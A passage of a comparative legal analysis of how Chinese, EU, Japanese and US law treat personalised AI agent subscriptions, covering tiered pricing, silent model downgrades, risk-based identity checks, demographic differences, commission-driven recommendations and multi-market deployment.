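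Under US federal law, the $26 is lawful if disclosed, but the duty to disclose it rests on a draft from the FTC. Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, the question is whether a reasonable customer would assume that everyone pays the same. In its August draft, the FTC assumes that customers would do so on ordinary product pages, which would include a page selling subscriptions, so silence would probably be deceptive. Until a court agrees, a company that stays silent has a fair chance of winning.

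The bans in Maryland and New Jersey apply to groceries, so they do not cover AI subscriptions. Connecticut's ban applies to retail sellers, which Frankfurt Kurnit's *Midyear personalized pricing roundup* describes as businesses that sell tangible goods. Even if the ban extends to some digital goods, an agent that runs on the company's servers looks more like a service.

New York's notice requirement applies to AI subscriptions, so the $26 price is currently lawful there too if disclosed. The exemption for subscribers doesn't cover Ben, because he has no contract when he returns. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, the duty covers any price difference that results from personal data, so Ana may need to see the same notice if the company used her data to offer her $20. InfoLawGroup, in *Making Sense of New Surveillance, Dynamic, and Algorithmic Pricing Laws*, considers it unclear whether the duty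 covers discounts.

The company might say that $26 is the regular price and that Ana is getting a discount. It would still need a notice beside Ben's price in New York, but it might not need one in Connecticut, where the online notice requirement covers only price increases.

Two unsigned New York bills, the state's One Fair Price Act and the city's ban, would make the tiered agent unlawful. Ben could not sue for his $6 under the version of the state bill that passed. DLA Piper (2026) described an Assembly bill, A9349, that would have let consumers claim up to $5,000 per violation.

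The company could lawfully charge Ben the same $26 in all four jurisdictions if it published $26 as its standard price and offered every new subscriber $20 for the first three months. Ben would then pay the same price as every other returning user, and he could read the reason on the website. He would still pay $26, but the company would no longer be charging him more because of how much he had relied on the agent.

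### A weaker model for users judged low-value

Suppose that Ben pays $20, the same as Ana. The system predicts that he will never buy a more expensive plan, so it sends his requests to a cheaper model without telling him. If the plan named the model and Ben got another one, the company would have made a false claim, which all four legal systems prohibit. The case is harder if the plan promises a capable agent without naming the model.

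In the EU the silent downgrade is probably unlawful even then, because the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading omissions after a sale as well as before it. The main question is whether the average subscriber would have acted differently if they had known about the downgrade, for instance by cancelling. Many would, since an agent's main value is the quality of its answers.

A French regulator has applied the rule to Apple, which agreed in 2020 to pay €25 million because it had not told iPhone owners that software updates could slow down phones with ageing batteries. Ben could also rely on the 2019 directive on digital content and services, which entitles him to the performance people can reasonably expect of a service of that type. If the company told subscribers that it chose their model partly based on their predicted spending, it would have a much better defence, though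 Ben could still object to the profiling.

### Is service quality a "transaction condition" in China?

Article 21 covers differences in "trading conditions" ("transaction conditions" in some translations) and gives price as its only example. Whether the silent downgrade breaks the ban depends on whether the model that answers Ben also counts as a trading condition.

The case for a narrow reading starts from ordinary usage, since buyers agree on prices, deposits and delivery dates, and seldom on how much computing power a supplier will use. When Chinese regulators returned to the practice in 2024 and 2026, they wrote about prices and charges. Asia Growth Partners' consultancy guide, *Algorithmic recommendation provisions*, likewise explains Article 21 in terms of price discrimination and "pricing algorithms", and PolicyCN's *Beijing releases new rules to regulate internet platform pricing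 behaviour* describes the April rules as forbidding different prices for the same product under identical conditions. A narrow reading would also spare inspectors from judging every technical choice a provider makes, such as sending easy questions to a smaller model.

A broader reading of Article 21 has better support in related Chinese laws. China Justice Observer summarises the ban as covering "prices and other transaction terms", which implies that it extends beyond price. The market regulator's 2023 rules on abuse of dominance count different quality grades and different after-sales service among the differences in trading conditions that a dominant firm may not impose without good reason. The Consumer Rights Protection Law lists guaranteed quality alongside reasonable prices as one of the fair trading conditions consumers are entitled to, and Article 21 itself requires providers to protect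 the right to fair trade.

The dominance rules bind only dominant firms, but there is no obvious reason why a quality grade should be a trading condition for a large seller but not for a small one. The broader reading is therefore better, at least for which model a subscriber gets, though it is less convincing for a few seconds' difference in speed. If the broader reading is right, the company would struggle to show that the downgrade was reasonable, because Ana and Ben pay the same price and differ only in what the company expects to earn from them later.

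No Chinese court or regulator appears to have adopted this reading, and enforcement has so far focused on prices. The question is unsettled, but a cautious company would assume that the downgrade is unlawful.

### Is a hidden downgrade deception where no rule covers tiers?

US federal law has no rule on service tiers, so the downgrade is unlawful only if it is deceptive or unfair under Section 5. The company would argue that it did not deceive users because it made no promise about the model. It could cite a 1984 FTC decision about tractors that could spray hot fuel at their drivers. Under that decision, a half-truth is deceptive, but a pure omission, where the seller says nothing on a subject, usually is not.

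Gilman's objection to the agency's draft on prices also applies to quality, because someone would have to establish how many subscribers expect equal treatment. Providers can also argue that users already expect an agent's performance to vary, since companies constantly change models and ration computing power.

The opposing argument is that a plan with one name, one description and one price implies that subscribers get the same thing. If so, the company's description of the plan is a half-truth if it omits the weaker model. The FTC reasoned similarly about prices in its draft. Customers' expectations also seem easier to establish here, since most people who know that companies match the model to the question would not guess that they match it to the customer's predicted spending.

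Two disputes over older services give the argument some support. In 2014 the FTC sued AT&T for slowing the connections of customers with "unlimited" data plans, in some cases by nearly 90%. AT&T paid $60 million to settle in 2019. But that plan contained an express promise, and the settlement sets no precedent for plans without one. In December 2024 the attorney general of Washington, D.C., sued Amazon, alleging that it had stopped using its fastest delivery service for Prime members in two mostly Black postal districts while still charging them the full fee, and had misled those who complained. Amazon said it had acted to protect its drivers. This case is closer to Ben's because some paying members allegedly received worse service without being told.

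The FTC could call the downgrade unfair without having to argue about promises. A small loss to many people can count as substantial injury, and Ben can't avoid a downgrade he can't see. The company would reply that the money saved keeps the plan at $20 for everyone, but neither side has data on this yet.

Oren Bar-Gill and Cass Sunstein argue in *Algorithmic Harm* (2025) that personalized prices and products mainly hurt people who lack information or make predictable mistakes, while well-informed buyers may gain. Their argument supports a duty to tell Ben, but it concerns what the law should require and doesn't show that Section 5 already requires it. The better argument is that the downgrade is deceptive, but its legality under federal law is unsettled.

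State consumer protection laws raise the same question, but customers can often sue under them. The new pricing laws add little. New York's unsigned bill concerns different prices for the same service, and the company would say that Ben paid the same price for a different service. If the system's judgement depended on his age or sex, California's Unruh Act would apply.

Japan's law on misleading representations also applies only if a claim makes the service look much better than it is. Under the Consumer Contract Act, Ben could cancel if the company had emphasised the plan's advantages and left out a related disadvantage, either deliberately or through gross negligence. Because that provision concerns how a trader persuades someone to sign, it fits a downgrade that was already planned when Ben subscribed better than one that began six months later. The outcome in Japan is therefore uncertain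 too.

### Identity checks for users scored as risky

Ben logs in from a new phone abroad, and the system gives his account a high risk score. The agent then can't spend money until Ben sends a photo of his passport and a selfie.

China allows this. Many online services there have to verify users' real identities, and a risk to transaction security is an accepted reason for treating customers differently. If the restriction has a major influence on Ben's rights and interests, Article 17 of the algorithm provisions entitles him to an explanation.

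In the EU, the answer depends mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR and how serious the restriction is. A pause that Ben can end in five minutes probably does not affect him significantly, but losing access for weeks to an agent that manages his bookings and bills probably does. In that case, the company would have to show that automatic screening was necessary for the contract, which is plausible for fraud, and let him ask a person to review the decision. Under the SCHUFA judgment, buying the score from another firm would not avoid these requirements if the company relied heavily on it.

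A face scan used to identify someone is sensitive data, so the company will usually also need explicit consent for the selfie and another way to verify people who refuse. With those safeguards, the check is lawful if the company discloses it.

Japan has no equivalent of Article 22, and the check is lawful there if the company has stated that it uses personal data to detect fraud. US federal law generally allows it too. If the company buys the score from a consumer reporting agency, such as a credit bureau, and refuses service because of it, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to notify the person. A careless system can be unfair under Section 5. In 2023 the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, after its cameras wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, more often in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

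The strictest relevant state law is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It requires a company to explain in writing why it is collecting a face scan and how long it will keep the scan, and to get the person's written consent. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The selfie is therefore lawful in Illinois with that disclosure and consent. A check that relied only on the passport number would not need this consent.

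### Age, sex and country of residence

All four legal systems let a company give children a more restricted agent to protect them, and some require it. The conclusions about age below apply only to adults, such as a plan that gives people over 60 a slower or simpler agent.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI services matter more here than Article 21, which names no protected trait. They require providers to take effective steps to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, country, region, sex, age, occupation and health, both when designing a model and when providing the service. The measures don't define discrimination, but giving women a weaker agent than men for the same price would almost certainly qualify and so be unlawful.

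Whether an agent may treat users differently by age is unsettled in China, because the algorithm provisions also require providers to consider the needs of older people, and an agent that speaks more slowly or double-checks payments may meet that requirement. China Justice Observer lists minors, older people and workers alongside consumers as protected from unreasonable differences in price and terms. However, the provisions cover the first three groups in separate articles, and the ban in Article 21 refers only to consumers. Differences by country of residence are generally lawful, since the rules govern services offered within mainland China and do not entitle users there to what the company sells abroad.

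The EU's rules differ by trait. The rule on sex is the clearest, because the 2004 directive on goods and services forbids treating customers worse because of their sex unless a legitimate aim justifies it, and the Court of Justice applied this principle strictly to insurance in *Test-Achats*. Rules on age come mostly from national law. EU law allows a slower agent for people over 60, but Germany's General Equal Treatment Act forbids age discrimination in mass-market contracts unless the firm has an objective reason.

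The Geo-blocking Regulation makes it unlawful to tier agents by the member state where a customer lives. An agent is an online service, so the company can't refuse a customer in Lisbon the plan or price it offers in Berlin. The company may still keep a feature out of the whole EU, as OpenAI did at first with the Pro version of its Dots agents.

Japan has no general statute against any of these differences, so they are lawful unless a court finds the treatment bad enough to be a tort. US federal law also allows them. Title II of the Civil Rights Act omits sex and age and may not apply to software, and federal lending protections for those traits would apply only if the agent took part in credit decisions.

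In California, lawfulness depends on the Unruh Act, which courts have applied to both sex and age. In 1985 the state's Supreme Court held that car washes broke the act by charging women less on "ladies' day", even though the discount was small and popular. An agent that gave one sex a better service would be unlawful for the same reason.

Judges have differed about age-based pricing. In 2015 one appeal court allowed a sports club to charge people under 30 less, on evidence that they had less money to spend. Another, in the Tinder case, later refused to accept age as a stand-in for income. Giving older subscribers a slower agent at the full price would be unlawful under either ruling, because income could not explain the difference.

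State pricing laws can be more lenient about group discounts. ICSC notes that Connecticut's law protects special prices for students, veterans, seniors and teachers. California's Unruh Act lists citizenship and immigration status as protected characteristics, but not country of residence, so a company may vary its service by where people live as long as it does not use residence as a proxy for either.

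A company may also treat groups differently without meaning to, as Poole-Dayan and her co-authors found for users with less education or weaker English. If a model served women or an ethnic minority worse, the EU's rules on indirect discrimination could apply, and the company would have to justify the result. China's duty to prevent discrimination also seems wide enough to cover this. The Unruh Act generally requires intent, so a Californian who sued would probably lose unless the company had known about the problem and chosen not to fix it.

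### Commission on the free plan

Suppose Ana pays $20 a month for an agent that looks for the hotel that suits her best, while Ben uses a free plan whose agent prefers hotels that pay the company a commission. The difference between the plans raises little legal difficulty, because Ben could buy Ana's plan. The legality of the design depends on whether Ben knows that commissions affect his results, and it is lawful in all four jurisdictions if the company discloses this.

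Busch's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026) is the most detailed analysis for the EU. Apple, Booking.com, Microsoft and others supported the series it belongs to, though Busch alone is responsible for its views. He thinks the consumer law rules that require sellers to explain rankings apply regardless of technology, and so probably cover an agent's recommendations. If he is right, the blacklist's ban on undisclosed paid placement in search results should cover them too.

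Busch is less sure about the Digital Services Act's rules on recommender systems, which apply only if the agent counts as an online platform. After the Commission published its proposal, he told Science Media Center Germany's *Digitalregeln* (2026) that neither that act nor the AI Act regulates agents that buy for consumers.

Busch thinks disclosure may not be enough. An agent's reasoning is harder to see than a page of search results, and an agent that has read its user's emails and calendar knows a great deal about how to persuade them. He suggests companies might have to build loyalty into agents as well as disclose who pays them. The European Law Institute, an association of legal scholars and practitioners, has published model rules that would require providers to disclose conflicts of interest.

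The proposed Digital Fairness Act would also require Ben's agent to get his confirmation for each purchase from a paying hotel. The recitals give sponsored suggestions and a merchant's product preferences as examples, according to Legal 500. The two-tier design would remain lawful, but the free agent would become less autonomous as well as less loyal. The act should be fully binding by 2030, according to the timetable that Science Media Center Germany cites.

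China's E-commerce Law requires platforms to label paid rankings as advertisements, and the April pricing rules repeat this. Those rules may not apply to the company while it only sells subscriptions, but the official definition of a trading platform includes matching buyers with sellers, which Ben's agent comes close to doing.

In Japan, undisclosed advertising has counted as a misleading representation since October 2023. The rule applies to the merchant whose goods the advertisement promotes, but only if the merchant helped decide the content. It may not cover a hotel that only pays commission, but labelling the recommendation as advertising removes the risk.

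The FTC's approach is older than AI agents. In 2013 its staff told search engine companies in a letter that paid results must be recognisable however people search, and that a voice interface should disclose them aloud. The agency acted on the same principle against the loan-comparison site LendEDU in 2020. State deception laws also prohibit undisclosed paid results.

US law is less clear on whether the company owes Ben loyalty. Human agents, such as lawyers and brokers, must put their clients first unless the clients agree otherwise, but the leading American summary of agency law treats a computer program as a tool that cannot be an agent. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted an injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity's shopping agent. Legal 500 reports that, under a federal computer crime statute, the court regarded the user directing the agent as the one accessing Amazon's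 systems. This supports the idea that an agent acts for its user, but not that it has a duty to act in the user's interest.

In *Governing AI Agents*, the law professor Noam Kolt uses agency law to analyse AI agents. He doubts that the usual ways of keeping human agents honest, such as monitoring and incentives, will work on systems that make many decisions quickly and for reasons nobody can inspect. If Kolt is right, a label on Ben's hotel satisfies the present rules but doesn't show Ben whether a better hotel was available.

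### The verdicts

An asterisk marks a verdict, or part of one, that rests on a draft, a proposal or an unsigned bill. Verdicts in the last column are based on the strictest state law that applies, and the state is named when a single law determines the verdict.

| Design | China | European Union | Japan | US federal law | Strictest state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published paid plan with a stronger model | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
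| $26 instead of $20 for a returning user | Unlawful | Lawful if disclosed | Lawful | Lawful if disclosed* | Lawful if disclosed (New York); unlawful if the state or city bill becomes law* |
| Silent switch to a weaker model | Unsettled | Unlawful | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Identity check for users scored as risky | Lawful | Lawful if disclosed | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful if disclosed (Illinois) |
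| Different service by age, among adults | Unsettled | Lawful, subject to national law | Lawful | Lawful | Unlawful (California) |
| Different service by sex | Unlawful | Unlawful | Lawful | Lawful | Unlawful (California) |
| Different service by country of residence | Lawful | Unlawful between member states | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Paying merchants favoured on the free plan | Lawful if disclosed | Lawful if disclosed; user must also confirm each purchase under the proposed act* | Lawful if disclosed | Lawful if disclosed | Lawful if disclosed |

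## Running one agent across several legal systems

A company that sells its agent in China, the EU, Japan and the United States has to find out which laws apply to it, then decide how much to vary the product by market. Most of these laws depend on where the customers are, so the location of the company's head office matters little.

### When a law applies to a foreign company

| Law | A company abroad must comply if |
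|---|---|
| China's 2022 algorithm provisions | It uses algorithms to provide internet information services in mainland China |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law | It handles the data of people in China to sell to them or analyse their behaviour |
| GDPR | It offers goods or services to people in the EU, or monitors their behaviour there |
| Proposed Digital Fairness Act | It targets consumers in the EU, as under the directive the act would replace |
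| Japan's platform act | It has enough Japanese sales in a listed category and METI designates it |
| Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information | It handles the data of people in Japan to supply them with goods or services |
| New York State's pricing notice | It does business in the state |
| New York City's ban (not yet law) | It sells or rents goods or services in the city |

Article 2 of China's algorithm provisions, in DigiChina's translation, covers the use of algorithms to provide services "within the mainland territory". A company that serves a few Shanghai customers from computers in Singapore could argue that it does nothing within that territory. This would not help it much, because China's data protection law expressly applies to companies abroad and has its own ban on unreasonable price differences.

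The GDPR applies to a company outside the EU if it offers services to people there. Regulators look for signs such as a European language or currency, and a website being accessible from the EU is not enough. The regulation also covers companies that monitor people's behaviour in the EU, as an agent that scores its users for risk probably does. The European Commission says the current directive on unfair practices covers any trader that targets EU consumers, wherever it has its offices. A contract clause choosing Californian law would not remove that protection, because consumers keep the benefit of their home country's mandatory rules when a trader directs its business there.

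Japan's platform act applies to foreign companies as well as Japanese ones, and the first group METI designated under it included Amazon, Apple and Google. A new AI agent would fall outside the act because none of its listed categories covers AI agents, but the data protection act would apply from the agent's first Japanese customer.

American states can regulate sales to their residents by companies elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. New York can therefore probably require a Texas company to show the state's notice to a customer in Brooklyn, but it would struggle to require it for a customer in Dallas.

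### One version, several versions, or switches

The company could apply the strictest rule everywhere. Microsoft did something like this in May 2018, when it gave consumers worldwide the main rights that the GDPR gives Europeans, such as seeing and deleting their data. A single version is cheaper to test and easier to explain, and a new law in one country is less likely to force a redesign. But the company can't offer anything the strictest law forbids, including personal discounts that customers in Tokyo might like. One government's decision can also affect customers everywhere. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals, Americans lost access to the two models as well.

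No legal system has the strictest law on every point. China is strictest on personalised prices, and California is stricter than the EU on age, so a company running one agent across all of them would have to combine rules from several places. Some of these rules conflict. Chinese services often have to verify users' real identities, while the GDPR forbids companies from collecting more personal data than they need.

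Another strategy is to build a separate version for each region. ByteDance runs the video app Douyin in mainland China and TikTok elsewhere, with separate accounts and content. A change demanded by one regulator then affects only one market, and local staff can handle it. But ByteDance pays for much of the engineering and moderation twice, and a user who moves from Shanghai to Berlin has to start again with a new account. Separation also did not satisfy American legislators, who worried about TikTok's Chinese owner.

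The third strategy keeps one core product and switches features on or off by region. Apple's iPhone software has allowed rival app stores in the EU since March 2024 and in Japan since December 2025, but not in most other countries. OpenAI likewise lets only American subscribers have a Dot pay at a checkout. Switches cost less than separate products, but the company has to locate its users reliably and test many combinations of features. Some customers will also get new features later. Apple Intelligence reached iPhones in the EU in spring 2025, about five months after the United States.

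### The same agent in four cities

Suppose the company launches in Shanghai, Berlin, Tokyo and New York. Its free plan earns commission from merchants, and its paid plan costs $20 a month and uses a stronger model. The company also uses a risk score to block some users' payments until they verify their identity. In every city, it has to describe the plans accurately and label results that merchants paid for. The table lists the main additional requirements.

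| City | Change | Disclose | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | Use a model registered with the regulator; let users refuse personalisation and delete their tags; open a complaints channel | How the algorithm broadly works and what it is for; its filing number; reasons when the risk score seriously affects a user | Purchase history and predicted spending as inputs to prices and, to be safe, to the choice of model |
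| Berlin | Offer human review where a block has serious effects; offer an alternative to a face scan; appoint an EU representative if there is no EU office | Any personalised price; the purposes of profiling; how the score worked where a block has serious effects | Secret downgrades; different plans or prices for different member states |
| Tokyo | Show the total price on the final confirmation screen | That the company analyses usage records to detect fraud | Nothing specific to these features |
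| New York | Nothing specific to these features | The state's required sentence beside any price set with personal data | Personalised prices, if the state or city ban takes effect |

Launching in Shanghai takes the most work. Under the 2022 provisions, a service with "public opinion properties" or the ability to mobilise people must file details of its algorithm within ten working days of launch, and update the filing within ten working days of any change. The first list of filed algorithms, which the regulator published in August 2022, included those of the shopping app Taobao and the delivery company Meituan, so the operator of a shopping agent should expect to file as well. Because the agent writes answers for the public, it probably also needs the security assessment that China requires for generative AI.

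A foreign company may not be able to use its own model in China. Alibaba's chairman confirmed in February 2025 that Apple had chosen Alibaba as a partner for AI on iPhones sold there. A foreign company would often need a licensed local partner too, so the Shanghai agent will probably be a separate product even if the other three cities share one.

The company would do better to meet Article 17 of the provisions with a version that searches without using the customer's history or tags, because an agent with recommendation switched off entirely would have little to do.

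The Berlin version may need rebuilding within a few years. If the Digital Fairness Act becomes law, the agent would need the act's autonomy settings and its extra confirmation step for merchants that pay commission. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers the proposed 12 months short for this redesign. The Commission could also add to the list of banned interface designs without a new law. Sibony and colleagues welcome that power because it would keep the list current, but it could also make a design illegal just after a company had finished it.

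The company can avoid much of this work by charging every customer in a market the same published price. It would need no notice of personalised prices in Berlin or New York, and would not have to worry about the New York bans or China's rule on prices. It would still need notices about paid results, controls over profiling and a way to contest the risk score. These are cheap enough to offer everywhere, and a user in Tokyo whose account the system wrongly blocks needs a human review as much as one in Berlin.

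### Decolar and prices by country

Running a different version of an agent in each region means treating users differently based on where they live, and Brazil has punished a travel site for doing that. Decolar is the Brazilian business of Despegar, an online travel agency from Argentina. Its rival Booking.com complained to prosecutors in Rio de Janeiro that Decolar used visitors' IP addresses, which reveal roughly where a device is, to show Brazilians higher hotel prices than foreigners saw. Booking.com said the gap was as much as 30% and that Decolar also hid some rooms from Brazilians at busy times such as the 2016 Olympics.

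Booking.com gathered better evidence than most shoppers could by having notaries in Brazil and Argentina run the same searches at the same time and certify the results (Vaz e Dias, Sant'Anna and Keller, 2020, *Novos horizontes negociais nas plataformas digitais*). Simultaneous searches make it hard to attribute a price gap to a change in demand. The first prosecutor still declined to investigate, reasoning that location-based pricing was not abusive in itself and suited the travel business. A reviewing prosecutor overruled the decision.

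In January 2018 the prosecutors sued Decolar for R$57 million (about $18 million) in collective damages. A judge refused an interim order the next day. The judge reasoned that different prices or missing rooms did not necessarily prove location-based discrimination. In 2020 procedural appeals were still delaying the case, which the court was hearing in secret.

In June 2018, Brazil's consumer protection authority fined Decolar R$7.5 million (about $2 million) for varying hotel prices by customers' location and ordered it to stop or face suspension. According to *Discriminação algorítmica, profiling e geolocalização* (Faleiros Júnior and Basan, 2021), the authority found no justification for charging different prices for a service that customers receive in the same place and on the same conditions. Decolar answered that it ran separate local sites in markets with different laws, and that the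 hotels set the prices. The authority held that even letting hotels set prices by the customer's location was unlawful. Brazil's consumer code has no specific rule on such prices, so the authority relied on its general clauses. The chapter *Personalized Pricing in Brazil* (2025) describes the fine as unprecedented, with no other known Brazilian case on prices that depend on a customer's characteristics.

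The decision poses a greater legal risk to some regional versions of an agent than to others. If an agent has different features in Tokyo and Berlin and is subject to different taxes and legal duties, the company can more easily defend charging different prices, because the service is not the same in both places. It would not have that defence if its agent quoted Brazilians a higher price for the same hotel room in Rio. The EU's Geo-blocking Regulation similarly entitles customers from other member states to book a hotel on local terms.

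Companies can also have good reasons to block users by location. Vaz e Dias and his co-authors mention copyright licences that cover only some countries, and compliance with local law. The Geo-blocking Regulation allows a trader to block customers where EU or national law requires it, provided the trader explains why. A company that uses regional switches should therefore be able to name the law behind each one.

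### Checking for bias without knowing who users are

The company can't find out whether its risk score blocks more members of an ethnic minority without knowing which users belong to one. The GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, religion and health. American lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, except for home loans. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would not require traders to process extra data to identify minors or vulnerable people. These rules protect privacy, but they make it easier for a company to avoid learning that its system discriminates.

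Airbnb found a partial solution for measuring racial disparities in the United States. It had an outside organisation judge guests' perceived race from their names and photographs, and kept the results separate from users' accounts. In 2022 it reported that guests perceived as Black succeeded in 91.4% of attempts to book, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as white. Using this method would be riskier in the European Union, because the Court of Justice treats data that indirectly reveal a sensitive trait as sensitive too. The AI Act allows limited use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias, with safeguards such as deleting the data afterwards.

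The company can also test the agent with invented users, as Poole-Dayan and her co-authors did, which requires no sensitive data about real people. But the tester chooses the invented users' addresses, so the test would not show that many of the company's minority customers live in postcodes the score penalises. To find that out, the company would still need some information about its real customers.

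### Living in one country and buying in another

Ana lives in Berlin. On a trip to New York, she asks her agent to buy a camera from a shop in Osaka. The GDPR probably still applies to the company behind the agent, because it offered her the service in Germany. Whether it applies to the shop is less clear. The Court of Justice held in 2010 that a trader does not direct its business at a country just because people there can open its website. Courts look for signs that it does, such as foreign languages, foreign currencies or international telephone codes.

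The shop in Osaka has none of these. Its website is in Japanese and its prices are in yen. Ana's agent translates the page, pays, and arranges for another firm to forward the parcel. The shop never sought a German customer, and Ana probably lacks the 14-day right of return she would have had with a German shop. She may not realise this if the agent lists both offers side by side in German. The agent could prevent this by showing next to each offer which country's consumer law applies.

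Agents can also drop legally required notices. If a retailer in New York personalises a price and displays the disclosure the state requires, an agent may read the page and report only the price. The retailer has arguably complied with the law, but the user doesn't learn that the price was personalised. An agent that acts for its user should pass such notices on, and the company running it could build this in before any law requires it.

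The retailer may not know where Ana is. If her agent runs in a data centre in Virginia, a site that sets prices by IP address might quote a price meant for Virginia, and might also apply Virginia's rules, although Ana is in Manhattan.

### Do EU rules spread?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls the worldwide spread of European rules the "Brussels effect". In her theory, companies adopt EU rules everywhere when the EU market is too valuable to leave, its regulators can enforce strict rules, and its consumers cannot move out of the regulators' reach. It must also be impractical or expensive to make a different version for everyone else. Foreign legislators may then copy the rules, partly because their own companies already follow them.

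The GDPR provides the best evidence for her theory. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites before and after it took effect in 2018, and found that the sites, even those the regulation did not bind, reduced their connections to outside technology providers. Governments also copied the GDPR. Brazil's data protection law gives people a right to have automated decisions reviewed, though Faleiros Júnior and Basan note that legislators later removed the requirement that a human do the review. Japan's smartphone act similarly follows parts of the Digital Markets Act.

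Companies have limited other EU rights to users in Europe. In August 2023 Meta and TikTok introduced feeds without profiling for European users, as the Digital Services Act required, but did not extend them to all users. Apple allows rival app stores only where the law requires it. In these cases the rules threatened the companies' revenue or control, and their software could detect where a user was. Bradford's last condition, that a company cannot practically offer different versions in different markets, was therefore not met.

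Personalised pricing is especially easy to confine to certain countries. The system already calculates a price for each customer, so adding a notice for Germans or turning the feature off for New Yorkers takes little work. The EU's rule is also not the strictest, because the notice it requires would not satisfy China's ban. If any rule on personalised prices spreads beyond its own territory, it is more likely to be a ban in a large market. Gedye expects New York City's ban to spread this way within the United States, where one online shop serves customers in every state and many firms would rather keep a single price list.
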